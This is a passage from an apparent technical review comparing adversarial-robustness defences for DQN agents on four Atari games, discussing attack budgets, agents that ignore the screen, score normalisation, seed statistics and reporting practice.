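$$L_{\text{adv}}=\max\big\{(y-\underline Q(s,a))^2,\,(y-\overline Q(s,a))^2\big\}+\sum_{b\neq a}\max\big\{(Q(s,b)-\underline Q(s,b))^2,\,(Q(s,b)-\overline Q(s,b))^2\big\},$$

where $\underline Q$ and $\overline Q$ are the lowest and highest Q-values that the bounds allow. The first part is the largest learning error that a perturbation could cause. The second part penalises any movement in the values of the other actions, whether or not it would change the agent's choice.

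In this loss, RADIAL bounds only the advantage stream, the part of the network that ranks the actions. If that stream stops responding to the picture, its intervals shrink to zero width and the second part of the loss is zero. The other stream can still use the picture to estimate how well the game is going, so the ordinary learning error need not become large. The agent would then prefer "up" on every frame. This is an inference from the formula and the scores, but it explains all five identical results.

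The same loss failed differently in other games. In RoadRunner the agent scored 40,815 on clean frames, 4,240 at a budget of 1/255 and 0 at larger budgets. Holding one button presumably scores much lower there than responding to the screen, so the network still had to use the image and never became robust. In Pong the agent averaged only 9.9 on clean frames.

The second agent that appears to ignore the frames is the one Li and colleagues trained with the 2-norm of the Bellman error and no defence. In Freeway it scored about 22 on clean frames and under both attacks at 1/255. Li and colleagues write that agents trained this way drop close to the lowest possible score under attack, which is true in the other three games but not in Freeway.

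Its certification rate was 0, probably because the bounds are loose for a network that did not train with them, whereas the RADIAL agent's was 1.000. The certification rate therefore can't show whether an agent ignores the frames. A direct test would be to count the actions, or to blank the screen and see whether the score stays the same.

An agent that does well on clean frames can still fall to this floor under attack. The PGD-trained SA-DQN scored 33.6 on clean frames, so it was clearly responding to the traffic. Under MinBest it scored 21.1, 21.3 and 21.8 at the three budgets, as one would expect if the attack left it pressing "up" and walking into cars. Li and colleagues point out that CAR-DQN scored 60% higher under MinBest, at 33.7. The difference is larger when measured from the floor of 21.7, because CAR-DQN kept nearly all the benefit of seeing the cars and SA-DQN kept none.

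WocaR-DQN's score of 20.2 under both versions of SHIFT, the attack that draws false frames, may also come from moving up regardless.

In Freeway, scores well below 21 mean that the noise is doing more than hiding the traffic. A standard DQN scores 0 at 1/255, so the attack must be making it choose actions that keep the chicken from crossing. Under PGD at 5/255, the PGD-trained CAR-DQN scores 3.8, far less than an agent could score without seeing the screen.

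Moderate losses also look small because an agent that always moves up already scores high. At a perturbation size of 5/255, the CAR-DQN agent trained with bounds keeps 83% of its clean score but only about half of its lead over the agent that always moves up.

### BankHeist

A standard DQN's BankHeist score falls from 1,317 to 22 under a PGD attack at 1/255. The four agents trained with bounds keep 81% to 88% of their clean scores at 5/255.

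This resilience comes from the training rather than the game. The PGD-trained SA-DQN's score falls to 966 at 1/255 and 36 at 3/255. The PGD-trained CAR-DQN still scores 908 at 3/255 but falls to 83 at 5/255.

The loss in BankHeist also depends on the attack. MinBest at 5/255 cuts RADIAL's score to 733, or 55% of its clean score, while CAR-DQN keeps 91%. Robust agents therefore lose little under PGD, but not necessarily under other attacks.

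Clean scores in BankHeist vary little from episode to episode. Zhang and colleagues reported an average of 1,235 points for SA-DQN, with a standard deviation of about 10. Differences of a few per cent between trained agents are therefore measurable, although they may still reflect luck in training.

Under a PGD attack at 5/255, SA-DQN and WocaR-DQN both lose a little over 200 points on average, but SA-DQN's scores vary by about 245 points between episodes and WocaR-DQN's by about 72. SA-DQN probably has some disastrous episodes among many good ones, while WocaR-DQN does moderately worse in most. WocaR-DQN would therefore be the better choice where a single disastrous episode is unacceptable.

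### How a stricter margin produced constant scores

An agent also got a constant score on BankHeist when Oikarinen and colleagues changed the margin in RADIAL's penalty, but the agent was probably not ignoring the frames.

The margin is a fraction $c$ of the difference $d$ between two actions' values on the clean frame. Suppose perturbations can lower the better action's value by up to $w_a$ and raise the other's by up to $w_b$. Rearranging the penalty shows that it is zero when

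$$w_a+w_b\le(1-c)\,d.$$

At the usual setting of $c=0.5$, the two values may together move by up to half of their difference. This limit falls to a quarter of the difference at $c=0.75$ and to zero at $c=1$. With no margin ($c=0$), the agents were not robust enough. The scores below were measured under PGD.

| Game | $c$ | Clean | 1/255 | 3/255 | 5/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 0.25 | 1,347.5 | 1,214.5 | 1,257 | 1,113.5 |
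| | 0.5 | 1,349.5 | 1,349.5 | 1,348 | 1,182.5 |
| | 0.75 | 896 | 896 | 896 | 896 |
| RoadRunner | 0.25 | 20,385 | 15,135 | 10,795 | 11,220 |
| | 0.5 | 44,495 | 44,445 | 39,560 | 23,820 |
| | 0.75 | 4,870 | 4,870 | 4,870 | 4,870 |

Oikarinen and colleagues think that 0.75 is too strict and that the agent falls back on a simple way of playing. In BankHeist this can hardly be holding down a single button, because the car has to find its way through a maze and the agent's 896 points beat the human score of 753. The agent more likely uses a few features of the picture that pixel noise of this size can't hide.

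The stricter BankHeist agent's constant score gives it no advantage under PGD, because the usual RADIAL agent still scores higher, with 1,182.5 at 5/255. The stricter agent might score higher under MinBest, which reduced the usual agent's score to 733 in Li and colleagues' test, but it was tested only against PGD.

In RoadRunner, a score of 4,870 is below the human score of 7,845, and an agent could conceivably earn it by running in one direction and collecting whatever is in its path. When Li and colleagues repeated the experiment, the strict agent scored 3,992, with a standard error of 482, on clean frames and under both attacks at every budget, seven cases in all. The identical averages and errors suggest that the agent played the same 50 episodes each time and that no attack affected the outcome. Without a record of its actions, nobody can tell whether it used the frames.

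Constant scores therefore have at least two explanations: the agent may be ignoring the picture, or it may be using only parts of it that the noise doesn't affect. Comparing the agent's score with the best score possible from holding down a single button would help distinguish them. The papers don't include this comparison for any of the four games.

### RoadRunner

The defences differ most clearly in RoadRunner. Under PGD at 3/255, the four agents trained with bounds score between 19,386 and 42,162. Their scores differ by about three points in Freeway and by about 10% in BankHeist.

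The game also reacts most to the details of training. Lowering RADIAL's margin to 0.25 left the clean BankHeist score almost unchanged but cut the RoadRunner score by more than half. Other changes follow the same pattern, as these changes in the clean score show:

| Change in training | BankHeist | RoadRunner |
|---|---|---|
| RADIAL with a symmetric penalty | −2% | −22% |
| RADIAL with tighter bounds | −1% | −21% |
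| CAR-DQN, only the largest error in each batch | −4% | −49% |
| CAR-DQN, plain average over each batch | −2% | −17% |

RADIAL's usual penalty compares the recorded action only with lower-valued actions, so it vanishes if the agent took its lowest-valued action. The symmetric penalty also compares the recorded action with higher-valued ones. This raised the BankHeist score at a budget of 5/255 from 1,182.5 to 1,305, but lowered the RoadRunner scores at every budget. Oikarinen and colleagues suspect that the stricter penalty makes mistaken Q-values harder to correct.

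The result for tighter bounds is more surprising, since tighter bounds describe the network's behaviour more accurately. But each entry comes from one trained agent, and RoadRunner results can change a lot between training runs. With a margin of 0.25, Oikarinen and colleagues' agent scored 20,385 on clean frames and Li and colleagues' scored 14,678. CAR-DQN performed similarly on RoadRunner when the parameter that sets the weight of large errors varied between 0.5 and 10, so the game is not sensitive to every setting.

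One possible reason for RoadRunner's sensitivity is that the score has no practical limit, so a fatal mistake early in the game loses all the points the agent would have earned later. If points accumulate at a steady rate, the score is inversely proportional to the frequency of fatal mistakes. By this estimate, PGD makes SA-DQN's fatal mistakes about 2.2 times as frequent at 3/255 and 15 times at 5/255.

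This estimate is too simple for clean play. If deaths came at random and each one ended the game, episode scores would vary by about as much as their average. In Zhang and colleagues' test, SA-DQN's clean scores varied by only about 17% of the average. Something more regular seems to end most games, possibly a stage the agents have not learned to pass.

Another likely reason is that the agents have not finished learning RoadRunner. After extra training, CAR-DQN beats the standard DQN's clean score there by 19%. In BankHeist, the best defended agent beats the standard DQN's clean score by only 2%, and standard DQNs already play Pong perfectly and Freeway almost perfectly. Because agents still have so much to learn in RoadRunner, any change that helps or hinders learning can change the score.

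Fast-moving hazards and small gaps between action values are also plausible causes. Testing this would require the gap between the values of the best two actions in each game and the number of frames in which a wrong action is fatal. The robustness papers don't report either of these, or the episode lengths for each game. The average gap of 0.04 was measured in Seaquest, which is not one of the four games, and Q-values also depend on how often a game gives rewards.

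RoadRunner results are noisy even when the agent stays the same. Three groups measured SA-DQN's certification rate in RoadRunner at 1/255, apparently for the same released agent, and got 0.475, 0.602 and 0.819. Their three rates were between 0.976 and 0.991 in BankHeist, and all 1.000 in Pong and Freeway. Scores from single RoadRunner episodes vary by about 8,000 points, so with 50 episodes per agent, a difference of less than about 3,000 between two agents' average scores could easily be chance. The averages for SA-DQN, RADIAL and WocaR-DQN under PGD at 1/255 differ by less than that.

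### Where each defence breaks

A defence counts as broken when either PGD or MinBest removes more than half of its lead over a floor score. The table below shows the lowest tested budget at which each defence breaks. The floor is 21.7 for Freeway, approximately the score from always moving up, and the lowest possible score for the other games. A dash means the defence did not break at any budget up to 5/255.

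The choice of floor matters in Freeway. With a floor of 0, the two PGD-trained agents would not break until 5/255, instead of breaking at 1/255 and 3/255. Some agents marked with a dash come close to breaking. At 5/255, RADIAL keeps 50.3% of its clean score in RoadRunner, and CAR-DQN keeps 51% of its lead over the floor in Freeway.

None of these scores indicates how an agent would handle the false objects that Sun and colleagues drew into the frames.

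| | Pong | Freeway | BankHeist | RoadRunner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible score | −21 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Score without using the frames | −20.7 (random play) | about 21.7 (always up) | 14 (random play) | 12 (random play) |
| Clean score of a standard DQN | 21.0 | 33.9 | 1,317 | 41,492 |
| Standard DQN breaks at | 1/255 | 1/255 | 1/255 | 1/255 |
| SA-DQN, PGD-trained | 3/255 | 1/255 | 3/255 | 3/255 |
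| CAR-DQN, PGD-trained | 5/255 | 3/255 | 5/255 | 5/255 |
| SA-DQN | 5/255 | – | – | 3/255 |
| RADIAL-DQN | – | – | – | – |
| WocaR-DQN | – | – | – | 3/255 |
| CAR-DQN | – | – | – | 5/255 |
| Useful for | finding the budget at which an agent starts to lose | checking whether an agent still avoids traffic under noise | measuring small losses, since clean scores barely vary | separating defences at 3/255 and above |
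| Not useful for | ranking defences at 1/255 | showing robustness with a score near 21.7 | predicting results in RoadRunner | separating robustness from better training |

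## Comparing results across games and across papers

An agent's average raw score over the four games is little more than its RoadRunner score divided by four. In Oikarinen and colleagues' test under PGD at 5/255, SA-DQN averages 1,122 points and RADIAL-DQN averages 6,263, and RoadRunner accounts for 95% of RADIAL-DQN's total. If RADIAL-DQN went from winning every point in Pong to losing every point, its total would fall by only 42, far less than the standard error of its RoadRunner score, which is 942.

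### Choosing a scale

The usual remedy is to subtract a low reference score and divide by the distance to a high one:

$$\text{normalised score}=\frac{x-x_{\text{low}}}{x_{\text{high}}-x_{\text{low}}}$$

If the high reference is the agent's own clean score and the low reference is the lowest score the game allows, the result is the share of its score that the agent keeps. Korkmaz's measure of damage is one minus this share. Subtracting the low reference matters in Pong, where scores can be negative. Dividing SA-DQN's score of −19.75 by its clean score of 21 gives −0.94, which makes no sense as a share. Subtracting Pong's lowest score, −21, from both numbers before dividing gives 3%.

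The table shows the same scores at 5/255 on five scales. The human-normalised rows use the human and random scores that Wang and colleagues list.

| High reference | Low reference | Agent | Pong | Freeway | BankHeist | RoadRunner | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| own clean score | lowest possible | SA-DQN | 0.03 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| | | RADIAL-DQN | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.54 | 0.82 |
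| own clean score | same, but 21.75 in Freeway | SA-DQN | 0.03 | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.07 | 0.43 |
| | | RADIAL-DQN | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.88 | 0.54 | 0.76 |
| standard DQN's clean score | lowest possible | SA-DQN | 0.03 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.44 |
| | | RADIAL-DQN | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0.82 |
| standard DQN's clean score | same, but 21.75 in Freeway | SA-DQN | 0.03 | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.36 |
| | | RADIAL-DQN | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0.76 |
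| human score | random play | SA-DQN | 0.03 | 0.93 | 1.51 | 0.43 | 0.72 |
| | | RADIAL-DQN | 1.18 | 0.98 | 1.58 | 3.04 | 1.70 |

In Freeway, SA-DQN keeps a larger share of its clean score under noise than the comparison agent (0.92 against 0.88), but it scores less (27.65 against 29.1) because its clean score was only 30.0. The share measures how much noise lowers an agent's score relative to its own clean score, so it can make a weak agent look better than it is. For example, an agent that always moves up keeps 100% of its clean score because it ignores its observations.

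Someone choosing an agent for noisy input would care more about the score it reaches under noise. Dividing both agents' scores by the same number, such as the standard DQN's clean score, keeps their order within each game. RADIAL scores higher in Freeway on that scale.

With a Freeway floor of 21.75, roughly what an agent scores by always moving up, the comparison measures how much of the benefit of seeing the cars survives. SA-DQN keeps 0.72 of its own lead over the floor and RADIAL keeps 0.64. SA-DQN is still ahead because each agent is measured against itself. When both are measured against the standard DQN, RADIAL leads by 0.60 to 0.49.

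Human-normalised scores are common in Atari research. They show whether an agent under attack still plays as well as a person, but they can hide the effect of the noise. RADIAL's RoadRunner score falls by almost half, from 5.68 to 3.04, but is still three times the human result. RoadRunner also dominates the average again, since this drop lowers RADIAL's four-game mean more than twice as much as a complete collapse in Freeway would.

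Aitchison, Sweetser and Hutter (2022), in *Atari-5*, had a similar problem, since human-normalised scores differed between games by orders of magnitude. They expressed each normalised score as a percentage $Z$ and took

$$\phi(Z)=\log_{10}\big(1+\max(0,Z)\big).$$

Averaging the human-normalised scores above in this logarithmic form and converting back gives 38% for SA-DQN and 154% for RADIAL, instead of 72% and 170%. The logarithm reduces the influence of RoadRunner and gives more weight to SA-DQN's collapse in Pong.

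### Episodes and training runs

Papers also differ in what they print after the ± sign. For SA-DQN's clean RoadRunner score, Zhang and colleagues give 44,638 ± 7,367, Oikarinen and colleagues give 45,870 ± 1,380, and Li and colleagues give 46,372 ± 882. The agent did not become more consistent. The first figure is a standard deviation, which describes how much single episodes vary. The other two are standard errors, which describe the uncertainty of the average:

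$$\text{standard error}=\frac{\text{standard deviation}}{\sqrt{\text{number of episodes}}}$$

The last two figures, from 20 and 50 episodes, each correspond to a standard deviation of about 6,200. The labels also need checking, because Oikarinen and colleagues label the same ± figures as standard errors in their main table and as standard deviations in an appendix table. The other two papers' results suggest that the main table is right.

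Standard errors help show whether two trained agents really differ. The standard error of a difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors. At 5/255 in BankHeist, RADIAL leads SA-DQN by 52.5 points with a standard error of 52, so the lead could easily be due to chance. Its Freeway lead of 1.45 points is about five standard errors, so it is almost certainly real for these two agents.

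It may still not be real for the two training methods. Training the same method again, with different random starting weights and different random moves, produces a different agent. If someone trains $R$ agents and plays $E$ episodes with each, the standard error of the method's average score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{R}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{episode}}^2}{R\,E}},$$

where $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ is the spread between agents and $\sigma_{\text{episode}}$ the spread between one agent's episodes. In RoadRunner the second is about 7,000. Suppose the first is 5,000, which is plausible given that two groups' RADIAL agents with the same reduced margin scored 5,700 points apart.

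| Agents | Episodes each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 5,100 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| 5 | 10 | 2,400 |

Playing twenty times as many episodes with one agent barely helps, while spreading the original 50 episodes over five agents halves the error. A paper that tests one agent for 50 episodes would report a standard error of about 1,000 here, because its data contain no information about $\sigma_{\text{run}}$. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a result from a single seed an anecdote. (A seed is the number that starts a program's random choices, and papers use the word for one independent training run.)

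Researchers use so few runs mainly because training takes so long. Li and colleagues trained 17 agents in each setting on simulated robots, where most agents took about two hours to train, and reported one with middling performance. Their Atari agents took between 12 and 27 hours each. Training all four defences on all four games with five seeds would occupy one graphics card for two months.

Reporting the median agent keeps one failed run from distorting the result, but it can hide how often training fails. If five runs score 45,000, 44,000, 43,000, 2,000 and 0, the median is 43,000 and the mean is 26,800. A reader who plans to train only one agent needs to know about the two failures. A paper should also state which score determined the median, because the middle agent on clean frames may be the worst one under attack.

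Large tables produce some apparent wins by chance. Li and colleagues' main Atari table covers four games and seven test conditions, which allows 84 comparisons between CAR-DQN and the three other defences trained with bounds. If the methods were equally good, about four comparisons would still pass a test at the 5% level. The Bonferroni correction, one of the remedies in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, which gives a threshold of 0.06%.

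### Averages that resist outliers

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, trained five algorithms 100 times on each of 26 Atari games. They then drew small samples from these runs to imitate ordinary papers, which typically use three to ten runs. The median score over games varied so much between samples that comparisons based on them could be wrong about which algorithm was better. Detecting a 25% improvement reliably took about 25 runs per game, and a 10% improvement took about 100.

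"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" recommends the interquartile mean (IQM) instead of the median. The IQM pools the normalised scores from all games and runs, drops the lowest quarter and the highest quarter, and averages the rest. It varies less between samples than the median, and a single huge score cannot dominate it.

A stratified bootstrap estimates the uncertainty in the interquartile mean (IQM). For each game, a program randomly draws as many scores as there were runs, with repeats allowed. It then computes the IQM of the scores drawn from all the games. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of these IQMs forms the 95% confidence interval. Drawing within each game keeps every game equally represented.

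Agarwal and colleagues found that these bootstrap intervals are too narrow with only three runs. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also recommends the bootstrap as the default, but notes that it needs more data to give tight intervals. Intervals based on Student's t-distribution are an alternative if the scores roughly fit its assumptions. At 95% confidence, they extend 2.8 standard errors either side of the mean for five runs and 4.3 for three.

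Neither the bootstrap nor the IQM works on the usual robustness table, which has one agent per game. The bootstrap would draw the same score for each game every time and return an interval of zero width. The IQM of four scores is the average of the middle two, which is the same as the median. For SA-DQN at 5/255, the middle two are 0.07 and 0.91, and their average of 0.49 is far from its score in every game.

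Even with many runs, the IQM can exclude every score from a game in which a method collapses completely. It drops the lowest quarter of scores, and each game in a four-game test supplies exactly a quarter. RADIAL's IQM, for example, would stay at 0.88 if its RoadRunner share dropped from 0.54 to 0. A robustness paper that reports an IQM should therefore also report the score in the worst game.

A performance profile, which Agarwal and colleagues also recommend, keeps this information by plotting the fraction of scores that exceed each threshold. At 5/255, all four of RADIAL's shares exceed 0.5, compared with two of SA-DQN's. But only one of RADIAL's shares exceeds 0.9, compared with two of SA-DQN's, so which agent looks better depends on how much loss is acceptable.

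### What four games can support

A few games can represent Atari well if researchers choose them for that purpose. Aitchison and colleagues collected published scores for 62 algorithms with results on at least 40 of the 57 standard games. They then searched every eligible set of five games for the one whose scores best predicted an algorithm's median over all 57. The best set, Atari-5, consists of Battle Zone, Double Dunk, Name This Game, Phoenix and Q*bert.

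| Set of games | Typical error in predicting the 57-game median |
|---|---|
| Name This Game alone | 27% |
| Three games from Atari-5 | 14% |
| Atari-5 | 10% |
| Atari-5 plus five more | 7% |
| The seven games of the first DQN paper | 39% |

One well-chosen game predicted the median better than the seven games that Mnih and colleagues used in 2013. Pong alone had almost no predictive value, probably because most algorithms reach its maximum score. None of the games in the four-game test is in Atari-5, although BankHeist is in a second set that Aitchison and colleagues chose for validation.

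These results concern clean scores, for which five games suffice because an algorithm that plays one game well tends to play many others well. Robustness may not carry over between games in the same way. At 5/255, SA-DQN keeps most of its score in Freeway but very little in RoadRunner, so neither result would be a good predictor of the other. Finding a representative set of games for robustness would require scores under attack for many defences on many games, and only a handful of defences have such scores on even four.

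A failure in any of the four games shows that a defence can fail, and results from all four can support a ranking within those games. They are weak evidence for a ranking on Atari in general. If every game were a fair coin toss between two methods, one of them would win all four 12.5% of the time. The four games are also not a random sample, and several defences tie in Pong at the standard budget.

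Larger tests are feasible. Oikarinen and colleagues needed 17 hours to train each agent, so training RADIAL on the Atari-5 games with five seeds per game would take about 18 days on one GPU.

The amount of randomness in the games also affects comparisons. Machado and colleagues found that evaluation methods on Atari had come to vary widely, and proposed sticky actions partly to standardize the source of randomness. The trained agents in the four-game test make no random choices, so much of the variation between episodes may come from how the episodes start.

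With sticky actions, an agent would also have to recover from moves it did not choose. Even if a certificate showed that no perturbation could change any action the agent chooses, its scores with and without an attack would match only on average, because individual episodes could end differently by chance.

The updated version of the Arcade Learning Environment supports the alternative modes of many games. Testing defences in several modes of the same game would be an easy way to check whether their ranking depends on the mode.

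### Differences in set-up

Two papers can use the same games, the same budget and the same name for an attack, and still run different tests.

| Setting | Choices in different papers | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Frames per decision | four for RS-DQN, one for SA-DQN and RADIAL | about four times the total change at the same budget |
| PGD steps | 4, 10, 30 or 50 | fewer steps may miss harmful frames |
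| Limit on the change | per pixel (ℓ∞) or total length (ℓ2) | equal values of ε allow very different changes |
| Ordinary training before the defence | 1.5 million steps for SA-DQN, 6 million for RADIAL and CAR-DQN | more time to learn the game |
| Episodes per score | 15, 20 or 50 | different uncertainty |

Differences in environment wrappers are easy to overlook. A wrapper is code that runs between the emulator and the agent, cropping and skipping frames, clipping rewards and sometimes determining when an episode ends. WocaR-DQN's official code uses a different wrapper from SA-DQN's and RADIAL's. This may be why the WocaR-DQN agent that Li and colleagues retrained scored only half the published figure in RoadRunner at 3/255, though ordinary variation between training runs could also explain the gap.

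Comparisons between algorithms often involve different networks as well. Oikarinen and colleagues' DQN shrinks the picture by moving its first filter four pixels at a time, while their A3C network moves its filters one pixel at a time and shrinks the picture with max-pooling. A3C also had 20 million steps of ordinary training, against 6 million for the DQN. Any of these differences could explain A3C's greater robustness at 1/255.

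The rule for choosing actions at test time can matter just as much. In their main tests, Oikarinen and colleagues made A3C and PPO take the most probable action instead of sampling from the policy as in training. In the platform game CoinRun, they tried both rules on the same agents. At 5/255 on the training levels, the undefended agent scored 3.3 when it took the most probable action and 6.4 when it sampled. RADIAL's lead over the undefended agent was 4.0 points under the first rule and 1.5 under the second.

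Starting two methods from the same weights, as with RADIAL and CAR-DQN, makes a comparison fairer because neither method benefits from a better starting agent. But repeated runs from one released agent vary less than complete training runs would, because they all share the same first 6 million steps. Li and colleagues write that all their baselines started from the same standard DQN. This cannot be true of the released SA-DQN agents in their table, which had a shorter period of ordinary training, so the statement may refer to the agents in their training curves.

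Baseline scores copied from an earlier paper still reflect that paper's test set-up. RS-DQN's copied scores, for example, were measured under four-step PGD. Oikarinen and colleagues could not add RS-DQN's scores at perturbation sizes of 3/255 and 5/255 because Fischer and colleagues had released neither code nor agents.

Copying can also spread mistakes. In Oikarinen and colleagues' main table, RADIAL scores 1,348 in BankHeist at 3/255 and 1,182.5 at 5/255, but a table in their appendix lists 1,348 under 5/255. Anyone who copied the second table would conclude that RADIAL's score did not drop at 5/255.

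The point in training at which agents are scored can also decide a comparison. Agarwal and colleagues describe an algorithm called CURL that seemed to beat an older one, DER. CURL's published score was the best it reached at any point during training, while DER's came from the end. DER scored far higher when measured the same way as CURL. A robustness paper would have the same bias if it compared the best of several saved versions of its own agent under attack with the final version of a rival.

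### The area under the curve

A common software library would remove some of these differences. In *RoAd-RL*, Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026) released one that lets researchers combine any supported agent, attack and defence without rewriting the test. They used it to test DQN, PPO and soft actor-critic agents on a simulated moon landing (LunarLander) and a driving task (Highway). Their benchmark has no Atari games, and the agents receive 8 or 25 numbers instead of a picture, so its results cannot be compared with those of the four-game test.

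Their main measure summarises a whole range of budgets. If $R(\varepsilon)$ is the average score at budget $\varepsilon$, it is the area under the curve of scores, divided by the area the agent would have without an attack:

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon_{\max}\,R(0)}\int_0^{\varepsilon_{\max}}R(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon$$

A value of 1 means the agent loses no score on average. Linear interpolation between the tested budgets in Oikarinen and colleagues' RoadRunner results, up to 5/255, gives values of 0.58 for SA-DQN and 0.86 for RADIAL.

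The result depends on which budgets the experimenter tests. In Pong, SA-DQN's score collapses somewhere between 3/255 and 5/255. If it falls steadily between those budgets, the area under its score curve, measured from −21, is 0.81. The area could be as low as 0.61 if the collapse comes just after 3/255, or close to 1 if it comes just before 5/255.

Mohan and colleagues warn against reading values above 1 as a sign of robustness. Their undefended PPO agent in LunarLander had values between 1.28 and 1.47 under the three attacks. It had learned the task badly, with a best average of 122.5 points compared with 273.4 for DQN, and small perturbations sometimes improved its play by chance. Dividing by a low clean score made the improvement look large. With one of the defences, the same agent had a value of −16.6, because LunarLander scores can be negative and the formula does not subtract a minimum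 score.

A value of exactly 1 can be suspicious too. In Highway, the PPO agent got 1.000 in all 21 combinations of attack and defence in the results table, although some of those defences badly hurt the soft actor-critic agent's performance in the same environment. The PPO agent may have been driving in a way that hardly depends on what it observes, much like the Freeway agents that always move up. Testing it with blank observations would show whether it was.

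For the benchmark, Mohan and colleagues trained one agent for each algorithm and task, then ran 40 episodes at each budget for each of three random seeds. The seeds vary only the episodes, so the results cannot show whether a newly trained agent would do equally well.

### A reporting checklist

- Give raw clean and attacked scores for every game, along with any normalised ones.
- State both reference scores used for normalising. In Freeway, include the score from always moving up.
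- Train several agents per method and game. Report the number of agents and episodes separately, and show the failed runs.
- Say whether ± means a standard deviation, a standard error or a confidence interval, and whether it covers episodes or training runs.
- Test enough budgets to show where the score starts to fall, and include random noise at each.
- Describe the attack fully: its objective, number and size of steps, starting point and limit on the change.
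- List the wrapper, frame stacking, available actions, sticky actions, network and starting weights.
- Test rival agents again in the same set-up. Mark any copied score and give the conditions it came from.
- Report the worst game and the strongest attack beside any average.
- Release the trained agents, so that others can attack them with methods that do not exist yet.
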